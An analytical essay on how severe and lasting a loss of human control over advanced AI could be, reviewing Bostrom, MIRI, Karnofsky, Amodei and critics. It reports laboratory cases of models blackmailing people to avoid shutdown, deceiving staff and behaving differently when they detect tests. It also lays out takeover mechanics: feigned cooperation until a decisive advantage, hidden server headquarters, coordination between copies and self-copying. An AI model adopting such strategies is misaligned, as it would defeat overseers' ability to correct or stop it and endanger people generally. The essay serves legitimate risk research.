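# How costly losing control of AI would be if it surpassed people in strategy and innovation

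## What the claim says and what it depends on

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Governments, AI companies and academic researchers now treat it as one of the serious risks of advanced AI. Much of the debate is about how likely it is. How much harm it would do is a separate question, and one answer is that the harm depends on what the system can do. On this view, today's failures do little harm because today's systems are weak at strategic planning, political influence and technical development. If AI outdid people in these areas, a loss of control could become total and permanent.

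The claim mainly concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. Agents already sometimes ignore instructions, and in 2026 some attacked outside organisations. But current systems fall short of what a full loss of control would require, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a July research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Experts disagree about whether or when stronger systems will arrive.

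### What counts as losing control

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss has to last. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes a coding tool that ignores one order. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses a stricter definition, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The stricter definition is more useful for an argument about cost, because the looser one includes many ordinary software faults, most of which do almost no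 harm.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that the literature rarely explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control therefore depends on who holds it and at what level, so a company can lose control of an agent while the state keeps control of the company. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss. On this account, AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every kind of intellectual work) can already take some control away from people. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask who would lose control, and over what, when assessing any claim about cost. The claim here concerns the top level, humanity's ability to decide its own future.

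People can lose control of AI passively or actively. In a passive loss, they hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes people delegating important decisions to AI systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In an active loss, the AI system works against human direction, for instance by hiding what it does, copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown.

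The distinction affects how bad a loss of control would be, because cleaning up is different when the system is working against you. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to remove and contain, and notes that a capable agent seeking power would also be trying to spread. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, advises emergency planners to treat the two cases differently. For an accidental loss, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange, because the trouble stops once someone cuts the links between the systems involved. For an adversarial one, he recommends planned escalation, because the system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the emergency measures relax. But his accidental category also includes slow dependence,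 in which people have lost the skills to run things themselves. A circuit-breaker looks much less helpful in that case, because switching the system off would also shut down whatever people had come to rely on.

### How bad, and for how long

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost along two dimensions. Severity is how much harm a loss of control does and to how many people. Persistence is how hard it is to end, which the paper splits into how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to halt any process the system has already started. Both parts matter because, in an engineered pandemic for example, shutting down the system that designed the pathogen would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

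From these dimensions they derive three degrees:

- A deviation does some harm and is easy to contain. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after an explicit instruction to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator, told only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and bought it.
- A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
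- A strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the clearest case.

Stix and colleagues classify an event as a deviation, not a loss of control, if it causes less than about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Bounded losses start at that threshold, which is the inflation-adjusted version of the figure US agencies used in 2011 to mark a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the cost of only 12, with estimates from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 are bounded losses and four are strict.

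This vocabulary is helpful, but the chart behind it cannot support much of the argument about how bad losing control would be. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for severity and persistence, and they enter the same figure for both, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. The chart therefore assumes that worse losses last longer, which the argument needs to establish. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect and invite better ones. The chart also has no place for a world in which people live comfortably but never again have a say in anything that matters, because that world would score low on economic damage and as high as possible on persistence. They leave human disempowerment out of their scope.

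Gruetzemacher points out that a loss of control from which people cannot recover could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely without causing extinction or even catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues record another view, that losing control is a harm in itself, whatever happens next. So "permanent loss" includes outcomes in which people survive, and how bad it is depends partly on how much people value being in charge.

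### What it would mean to surpass people

In this argument, strategic ability is skill at choosing actions to reach a goal over long periods, under uncertainty and against opponents. Political influence is the ability to change what voters, officials and institutions do, through persuasion, money, access, alliances or threats. Technical development is discovering, designing and building new technology, including better AI.

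Carlsmith uses a similar list. He calls an AI system's capabilities "advanced" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a system could meet it and still be bad at many other things. Carlsmith says he defined the category broadly enough to include some systems that would not be threatening even in large numbers. Having such capabilities is closer to a necessary condition for disaster than a sufficient one.

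Being better at a skill can also matter less than it seems to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interests, and suggests that a system with this skill could steer politics towards more data centres and less regulation of AI. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, draw the opposite lesson from a similar comparison, pointing out that greater intelligence can be of little help in talking a toddler out of a toy.

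The claim also depends on whom the AI has to surpass. Chess programs on an ordinary laptop beat every human player, and nobody has lost any power as a result. Carlsmith concedes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, not individuals. He replies that AI agents can form groups and use technology too, while human organisations remain limited by human abilities. Barak and Edelman think the usual comparison leaves out the AI that people will have themselves. They call this "short-term AI", meaning systems that produce code, designs or analysis that someone can judge on its merits. In their view, the contest that matters is between people with short-term AI and a "long-term AI" that sets its own strategy over years. They picture two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

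A single expert is a sensible yardstick for asking whether better-than-human performance is possible. It is the wrong one for asking whether anybody could resist. For that, the opponent is everyone, with all their tools and any AI systems still on their side. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the point as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap G widens whenever AI capability grows faster than the capacity to control it. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, and the paper gives no threshold for when it becomes so. AI could therefore outdo the best expert without a harmful loss of control. Such a loss also does not strictly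 require AI to outdo the best expert or surpass people in every domain, because a more limited system can cause serious trouble if people deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions.

### The argument, premise by premise

The closest published version is Carlsmith's, which has six steps and ends in existential catastrophe by 2070. He first put the overall probability at about 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. At his fourth step, AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. At his fifth, this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The dispute over cost is about the distance between those two steps. Spelled out for the three skills, the argument needs these premises:

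1. There is headroom above human performance in strategy, political influence and technical development. That is, it is possible to be much better at them than the best people are.
2. These skills yield power over people and resources.
3. People, and other AI systems, could not counter that power.
4. A system out of control would use the power against human interests.
5. The result would be hard to reverse.

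Carlsmith argues that there is headroom above human ability because the brain is physically limited. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can run some ten million times faster. These limits make it very plausible that machines could think faster than people and keep track of more at once, but they don't show that faster thinking leads to much better strategy. Barak and Edelman argue that the social world is chaotic, so beyond some point in the future even the cleverest planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. Headroom may well differ from skill to skill. Technical development is especially important because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. If that works, an AI that surpasses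 people in technical development could use that skill to gain the others.

If premises 2 and 3 both hold strongly enough, the AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith does not require a single system to hold all of that power, since many systems could together disempower people.

Premise 4 is about misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The claim depends on misaligned systems also seeking power. Carlsmith allows that systems with no tendency to seek power could do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allowed, and they would not resist losing that power if people intervened.

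Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 concern the cost of losing control. Premise 4 mainly concerns the likelihood, because misalignment is a large part of why anyone expects to lose control. Premise 3 also affects likelihood, since it is easier to lose control of a system that nobody can counter, and premise 4 also affects cost, since the harm depends partly on how hostile the system's aims are. The premises fit passive loss of control badly, because people who have handed over their decisions do not need to be defeated and can be harmed without any system aiming to harm them.

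The list also leaves out the deployment environment. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing can do things that a customer-service chatbot cannot, even if the same model runs both. The harm from losing control therefore depends partly on what access people give the AI.

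Some evidence suggests that more capable AI systems are not always more likely to cause a loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, below the framework's threshold for a loss of control to become possible. Larger scale and reasoning tended to raise scores, but among the most capable systems, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ranking no longer matched capability. Newer models have since surpassed both, so this pattern may not hold for the most capable models now. There is also little direct evidence on likelihood. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss-of-control scenarios as weakly plausible based on the studies so far, and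 attributes this rating to immature evaluation methods rather than low risk.

### Putting likelihood and cost together

Risk assessment, as the earlier *Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes it, has to cover how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. For permanent losses the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected permanent loss = chance of losing control × chance that the loss is permanent

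Take two systems. The numbers are invented.

| System | Chance of losing control | Chance that a loss is permanent | Expected permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Stronger | 2% | 50% | 1% |

People lose control of the stronger system one-fifth as often, but it is still ten times more dangerous. Its developers could truthfully claim a much better safety record.

All of this depends on the 50% chance that losing control of the stronger system would be permanent. If that chance were 5%, the two systems would be equally dangerous, and below 5% the stronger one would be safer. The argument can therefore hold even if a permanent outcome is unlikely, as long as the chance of permanence rises faster with ability than the chance of losing control falls.

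The formula ignores losses of control that people recover from, which are far more common with the weaker system. Suppose that, for both systems, a temporary loss does harm T and a permanent one does harm L. The expected harm is then 0.001L + 0.099T for the weaker system and 0.01L + 0.01T for the stronger one, so the stronger system is worse if L is more than about ten times T. If permanent loss means extinction, L is easily that large. If it means that people permanently have somewhat less influence, while a temporary loss could mean months without electricity, it is much less clear which system is worse. The calculation also leaves out the practice people get from often losing and regaining control of a system.

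### The main positions

Those who expect a total and permanent loss accept all five premises and think that a sufficiently capable AI system would gain power faster than people could take it back. Barak and Edelman argue that strategy and invention give only limited power, because long-range planning soon stops being useful in an unpredictable world and people will have AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues, whose work on gradual disempowerment Chin and colleagues summarise, are among those who expect people to lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state gradually and without a fight. Gruetzemacher argues that a prepared world can limit the damage, because even a superintelligent system depends on data centres, networks and electricity, and engineers can build in physical means of shutting these down that the system could not bypass, however clever it was.

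## The case that the loss would be total and permanent

People who expect a total and permanent loss give two arguments. The first is that an AI system will become so much better than people at planning, persuasion and invention that nobody can stop it. The second is that AI systems of roughly human skill will multiply until, together, they are more powerful than humanity. Writers often mix the two arguments, but each depends on different premises. The second could hold even if intelligence far above the human level turned out to be impossible or of little use.

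### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument from quality its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that he thinks might matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world:

| Superpower | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
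| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, getting people to do things |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

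A system wouldn't need to start with all six, because strength in one can produce others, and not only through AI research. A system that was good at making money could buy computing power, and one that was good at hacking could steal it. Either could then use the extra computing power to do more research. A system that was hopeless at AI research but very persuasive could get human researchers to do the work.

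Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Much of the conclusion follows from this definition. A system that could out-hack all the world's defenders combined would obviously have great power over anything that runs on computers. The claim that needs arguing is that a system would ever get that far ahead.

In his takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI", and recursive self-improvement raises its intelligence explosively, perhaps giving it whichever superpowers it still lacked. The system then makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to cooperate, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, with a decisive strategic advantage, it acts openly and may start by killing people to remove opposition. Speed matters because if the self-improvement took decades, rival projects could keep up, and no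 single system would outmatch everyone else combined.

Bostrom also gives a reason to think the loss would be permanent. He calls an agent with no opponents and no internal conflict a "singleton". A singleton that is patient and careful about threats to its existence needs surprisingly little ability to keep expanding, eventually across much of the accessible universe. He thinks human intelligence would be enough. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in getting rid of rivals, and an AI that had done so could take as long as it liked over everything else.

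The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the physical world, but Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Perhaps, he suggests, a supercomputer would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the guide's discussion adds that human power may come less from individual intelligence than from storing and passing on knowledge. These are good objections to an argument based on one very clever mind, but they weaken the wider case less because, as the same participant concedes, AI systems may be very good at storing and sharing information.

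### Why a capable system would wait

If people can stop a system today but won't be able to next year, it has a reason to behave well today. In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom calls the change from good behaviour to open conflict the "treacherous turn". He imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians, and engineers reduce the accidents by making the systems smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true until a system becomes strong enough to gain from misbehaving.

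The system need not have been lying all along. *Treacherous Turn*, a short summary of the idea, points out that a weak agent benefits from cooperation and trade, and that force becomes the better option only past some level of capability. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Then the system works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do it more reliably. It hides this idea if it can't yet prevent the sponsor from objecting.

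The choice to wait can be written as a simple inequality. A takeover attempt serves the system's goals better than continued cooperation only if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > C

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, W is the value to the system of winning, F is the value of failing, and C is the value of cooperating for now. If W is 100, F is 0 and C is 60, the attempt is worthwhile only when p is above 60%. And C includes the option of trying later, so a system whose position is improving should hold off even when its odds are already good.

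People can recover when an AI that plans poorly tries to take control and fails, but an AI that plans well would skip the attempts likely to fail and mostly make ones that succeed. Greater strategic ability would therefore make a loss of control more likely to be permanent, even if the system had no more power than before. The small, recoverable failures of weaker systems are therefore not reassuring about stronger ones.

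Some evidence suggests that AI systems behave differently when they seem to be under observation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its pre-release alignment tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it treat a test as real, the model behaved worse. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it is a long way from a model waiting for a chance to take over.

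The argument is weaker when a system could lose its chance by waiting. Developers retrain and replace their models often, and a system that expects to be replaced soon has a low C. The inequality then favours acting even when success is unlikely. Bostrom answers this for one kind of case, in which a system may not mind being replaced because it expects its successor to have similar goals. It might even malfunction in some reassuring way, so that engineers trust the next version more. But a system whose goals arose by accident in training can't count on its successor sharing them, unless the accident was caused by something the developers do every time. Some misaligned systems would probably act too early and fail, as would any that overestimated their chances. Those failures would give people some warning, though not necessarily from the systems that were best at planning.

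### No ceiling at human level

These arguments all assume that AI can far surpass people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, defends that assumption in *The Problem* (2024), partly by pointing to hardware. Like Carlsmith, MIRI compares the speed of transistors with that of neurons, and it adds that computers can have vastly larger working memory and storage. Evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain, because larger heads need a wider birth canal, which makes it harder to walk upright, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The same chips can run extra copies of the system. Because the system is digital, developers or the system itself can also redesign it far more quickly and deeply than anyone can redesign a brain.

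The argument also relies on history. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and was better than any human player after three days. MIRI considers this typical and argues that once AI can do a task at all, it soon does it far better than people, so there is no reason to expect AI to stay long at the level of the best human scientists.

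AI's performance at Go is good evidence that its progress doesn't naturally stop at human ability. It is weaker evidence about politics or war, because AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody can run millions of practice elections.

MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 190 years of thinking every week. MIRI therefore expects a conflict to be as one-sided as a modern army fighting one from the 11th century. The superintelligence would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could win. It could also prepare many plans at once, only one of which would have to work. Ten independent plans with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Real plans would not be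 independent, because people who discovered one would start looking for the others. Running many at once would therefore also make it harder to stay hidden.

MIRI expects the loss of control to be permanent because people would remain a threat to a superintelligence for as long as they could build a second one with different goals. A system with lasting goals would have a reason to permanently stop them from doing so. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon.

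Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the same case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but with a condition. According to *Book Review*, a sympathetic account, their claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably". The chapter on whether people could win a conflict is titled "We'd Lose". According to its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how an AI system could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop decisive technology.

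The book illustrates the argument with a fictional AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory much like a person's and thinks as one unified mind across a great deal of parallel hardware. The video makers AI in Context retold the story with more familiar technology. In *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling*, they explain that they made Sable a scaled-up language model running as many separate copies to show that the danger might not depend on any major breakthrough in design. The change also matters for the argument because separate copies, unlike a single mind, have to cooperate.

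Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one attempt. Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains their comparison with space missions, in which engineers can only approximate the real conditions before the craft arrives. A review in Lawfare says their book leaves three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. A reader commenting on the forum version of *The Problem* complains that it assumes a very fast rise in ability without saying so, and therefore skips steps the argument needs. The complaint seems fair. If ability rises slowly, people will spend years with systems that are nearly strong enough to win, and they might learn a lot from them. Defenders of the argument would have to reply that those systems hide what they are, so the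 whole case depends heavily on the argument that such systems would wait before acting.

### Karnofsky's army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought the danger did not depend on superintelligence. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI system that can do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, but no better than a person would, and asks how many such systems there would be.

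The answer depends on how much more it costs to train an AI system than to run it. Training involves passing an enormous amount of material through the model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. The trained model can then be copied like any other file, and each copy needs only enough computing power to produce its own output. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs very little to run on one computer.

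His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by analogy with biology. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. So:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts that at more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about five billion. He assumed a fairly early arrival date, around 2036, and says the report's central assumptions would have given more copies.

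The figure is only as reliable as those two inputs. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computing as producing the same amount. Karnofsky's numbers then imply a system trained on roughly 100 million years of experience, measured at its own running speed. Language models have needed far less. If a model is trained on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a copy doing a person's job produces ten tokens a second, the computing power used for training could run about 190,000 copies for a year. That is comparable to the staff of a very large company, but far below 5% of the world's workforce.

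Running costs have also changed since 2022. Developers now get better results by having models reason for longer or try a problem many times, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes costs as much computing as a small training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concludes that rapid growth in this kind of spending would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. Keeping Karnofsky's training figure and raising only the running cost shows how much it matters:

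| Running cost compared with Karnofsky's assumption | Copies for one year | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 300 million | 6% of the world's working-age population |
| 100 times higher | 3 million | The US armed forces, including reserves |
| 1,000 times higher | 300,000 | The staff of a very large company |

But Karnofsky expects the starting population to grow, as the copies earn money to pay for more hardware and find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have. There is also more hardware available than the training run used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that most AI computing power already goes to running models rather than training them. High running costs might therefore delay a huge AI population but not prevent it, which would give people more time.

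Karnofsky agrees that people could hinder the AI systems by switching off servers, but his appendix describes how the systems might get round this. They would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run servers safely. They could use payment, deception or threats to get human allies to rent buildings and equipment in the allies' own names. They could also exploit security holes in a company's servers and make the servers appear to be doing ordinary work. If they already operated drones for an army, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. A headquarters could then grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

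He thinks keeping the number of copies low would not remove the problem, because the unused computers would still be there. He describes them with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could rent or steal some computing power, make a few copies of itself, earn money and repeat the process.

Karnofsky himself says the appendix is a list of possibilities, and somebody could notice at each step. He relies on the general point that we should worry about a hostile population of skilled people on another planet, comparable in size to ours and growing fast, even if they could only reach us through the internet. That is persuasive if the AI population is comparable to ours, but much less so with 190,000 copies, at least until their number has had time to grow.

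### Amodei's country of geniuses

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies on the hardware used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". To judge the danger, he imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

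If that means each of them thinks ten times as fast as a person, they would supply as much labour as 500 million people. They would also work around the clock, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That multiplies the figure by about 4.4, to 2.2 billion full-time workers, each better than the best people alive. This is equivalent to more than 40% of the world's working-age population.

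They could not use all of that labour at full speed. Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the system. Suppose a fraction w of a project consists of waiting for things like experiments, deliveries and construction, and the rest is thinking, which AI does s times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If a tenth of the work is waiting, thinking ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 5.3, and MIRI's 10,000 times speeds it up by only 10. If half the work is waiting, the two figures are 1.8 and 2. So the thousandfold difference in thinking speed hardly matters unless waiting is a tiny share of the work, even though it looks like the biggest disagreement between Amodei and MIRI. MIRI accepts that tests take time, and compares superintelligence to a driver whose very fast car still has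 to get through traffic. But it argues that the share of work spent waiting can shrink. Designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are so expensive, and a superintelligence could treat every project that way. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow much quicker experiments. Many teams could also run experiments side by side, but only if they had the laboratories.

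Amodei concludes that such a country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, by force or through influence and control. He doesn't think the lack of bodies would save us, because the geniuses could operate existing robots, design new ones, and pay or manipulate people to act for them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this far too cautious. He argues that the country could obviously take over, and would probably end up in charge even without trying, as its share of the economy grew. He also expects it to improve itself so quickly that plans for years of coexistence with 50 million geniuses would already be out of date. A commenter on the forum version doubts that it would improve itself so quickly, because an AI smarter than people would see that building something much smarter than itself was dangerous, and might wait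 until it had solved its own alignment problem. The commenter still expects it to overtake humanity in the abilities that carry no such risk.

### What the two arguments need

Set against the five premises of the general argument, the two versions look like this:

| Premise | Argument from quality | Argument from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom above human ability | Essential, and there must be a lot of it | Not needed |
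| Skill yields power | Through better plans and new technology | Through labour, money and hardware |
| Nobody could counter it | People can't foresee or match its methods | People are outnumbered, and the AI they rely on joins the other side |
| The power serves aims that conflict with ours | One system with such aims is enough | A large share of the copies must have them and act together |
| The result is hard to reverse | The winner prevents any rival from arising | The copies hold servers, factories and weapons that people can't shut down |

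Bostrom's and MIRI's arguments assume that AI could far surpass people in strategy or persuasion, while Karnofsky's assumes that millions of copies would conspire, so doubting one assumption doesn't answer both arguments. Amodei's version is harder to dismiss than either, because more ability could make up for smaller numbers. But it could still fail if AI can't far surpass people and the copies don't cooperate, since there would then be many capable agents, a few of which cause trouble.

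Another reason the loss would be permanent applies to both versions. Mowshowitz points out that power among humans stays roughly balanced partly because people age and die, can only be in one place at a time, and have to rely on others with their own interests. A dictator's death often gives a country another chance, which it would not get under a population of AI copies with stable goals.

### Would the copies act together?

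Karnofsky begins by supposing that people, "for some weird reason", consistently build AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He is open about this supposition, and it is a fair way to isolate one question, but it takes a lot for granted. The systems would have to share an aim, find each other, communicate without their overseers noticing, agree on when to act, and keep the plan secret until then. He says only that they seem to have many options for communicating, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

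The plan gets harder to keep secret as the number of AI copies grows. If each of 300 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving it away, about 300 would. Karnofsky expects that people would see some warning signs but fail to act on them in time, as governments often do before revolutions. That could happen, but governments also put down many revolutions.

The best reply is that copies of one model are not independent. Mowshowitz expects them to be "essentially perfectly coordinated", because most would be instances of the same model and good enough at decision theory to coordinate. Roughly, each could work out what the others would do by considering what it would do itself, without sending messages. Amodei makes a related point against the hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Companies train their systems in similar ways, perhaps from a handful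 of base models, so the systems may all go wrong in the same way.

The harm from losing control depends heavily on whether AIs tend to fail together. Suppose each of Amodei's 50 million geniuses has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If they fail independently, about 500,000 are hostile and 49.5 million are not, which gives people an enormous advantage in any conflict. If they all share the same flaws, there is a 99% chance that none are hostile and a 1% chance that all of them are. The argument from numbers depends on a vast hostile population, which only shared flaws would produce, so shared flaws would make a loss of control less likely but far more complete. Amodei also worries about the independent case, because even a small hostile minority might succeed with weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against.

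However, sharing the same weights (the numbers that training produces) doesn't guarantee sharing the same aims. Amodei himself stresses that a model can show different personalities in different situations. One copy may misbehave after a strange sequence of events in a company's accounts department, while millions of other copies never do. Copies could also have conflicting aims, for example if each one pursued only the success of its own task. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary on the essay, lists coordinating many copies among the remaining obstacles to powerful AI at the time. That obstacle is likely to shrink, because developers want agents that work well in teams. But cooperating on an assigned project, with a manager and open communication, is much easier than organising a secret revolt, so success at the first is only weak evidence that copies could do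 the second.

### The assumption of hostile aims

Karnofsky also assumes hostile aims, and leaves the question of why AI systems would have them to later essays. He thinks that once we accept that such systems could defeat us, the burden of proof should be on their builders to explain why they would be safe, since few existing things could end civilisation if they tried. That is a reasonable principle for deciding how careful to be, but we can't use it to predict how a loss of control would go, because that depends on what the systems pursue.

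MIRI says an AI wouldn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. A system with almost any ambitious long-term goal would find people in the way, like crabgrass on a construction site, because it could use the resources we depend on and we might try to switch it off. Amodei objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. In his experience, models don't single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He says they pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and later training selects among these. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would find power just as useful as one with a single goal. That is right, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, whose claim is also about how models pursue their goals. A model trained to work in certain ways might never look for the most effective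 route to power.

He thinks that some of the many strange behaviours models develop will be coherent, persistent and destructive, though he rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable. He points to laboratory experiments at Anthropic. In one, Claude deceived and undermined the company's staff after being given training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. In another, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and models from other major developers often did the same.

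These experiments show that harmful behaviour can arise without anybody intending it. But they involve short episodes, and a total and permanent loss would require aims that last for years. The argument from numbers also requires a huge population to share those aims. Amodei expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. If so, the training that makes AI agents more useful may also give them the persistence that these episodes lack.

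## The case that strategy and invention buy only limited power

Even if an AI system had lasting aims that conflicted with ours, and its copies acted together, it would still have to win. Sceptics give two reasons to doubt that it could, and people on both sides often confuse them. The first, an objection to premise 1 of the general argument, is that AI will not exceed people by much at the things that matter, because there is little room above the best human performance. The second, an objection to premise 2, is that exceeding people, even by a lot, would not bring much power.

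How far AI surpasses people at a task doesn't determine how much power it gains. Chess programs are far better than any person and have no power, while a share-trading program that was right slightly more often than its competitors could make a fortune. So evidence that AI has pulled far ahead at some task doesn't refute someone who doubts that the task confers power, and evidence that people have kept up doesn't reassure someone who thinks a small lead is enough. Losing control of AI would do less harm if AI didn't pull far ahead in strategy and invention, or if pulling ahead conferred little power. Someone who gave each of these a 50% chance of being true, independently, would be left with a 25% chance that neither was.

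### Why planning far ahead stops paying

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman mainly raise the doubt about headroom. They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but they doubt it would gain much from "three-dimensional chess", their name for long strategies too intricate for people to follow.

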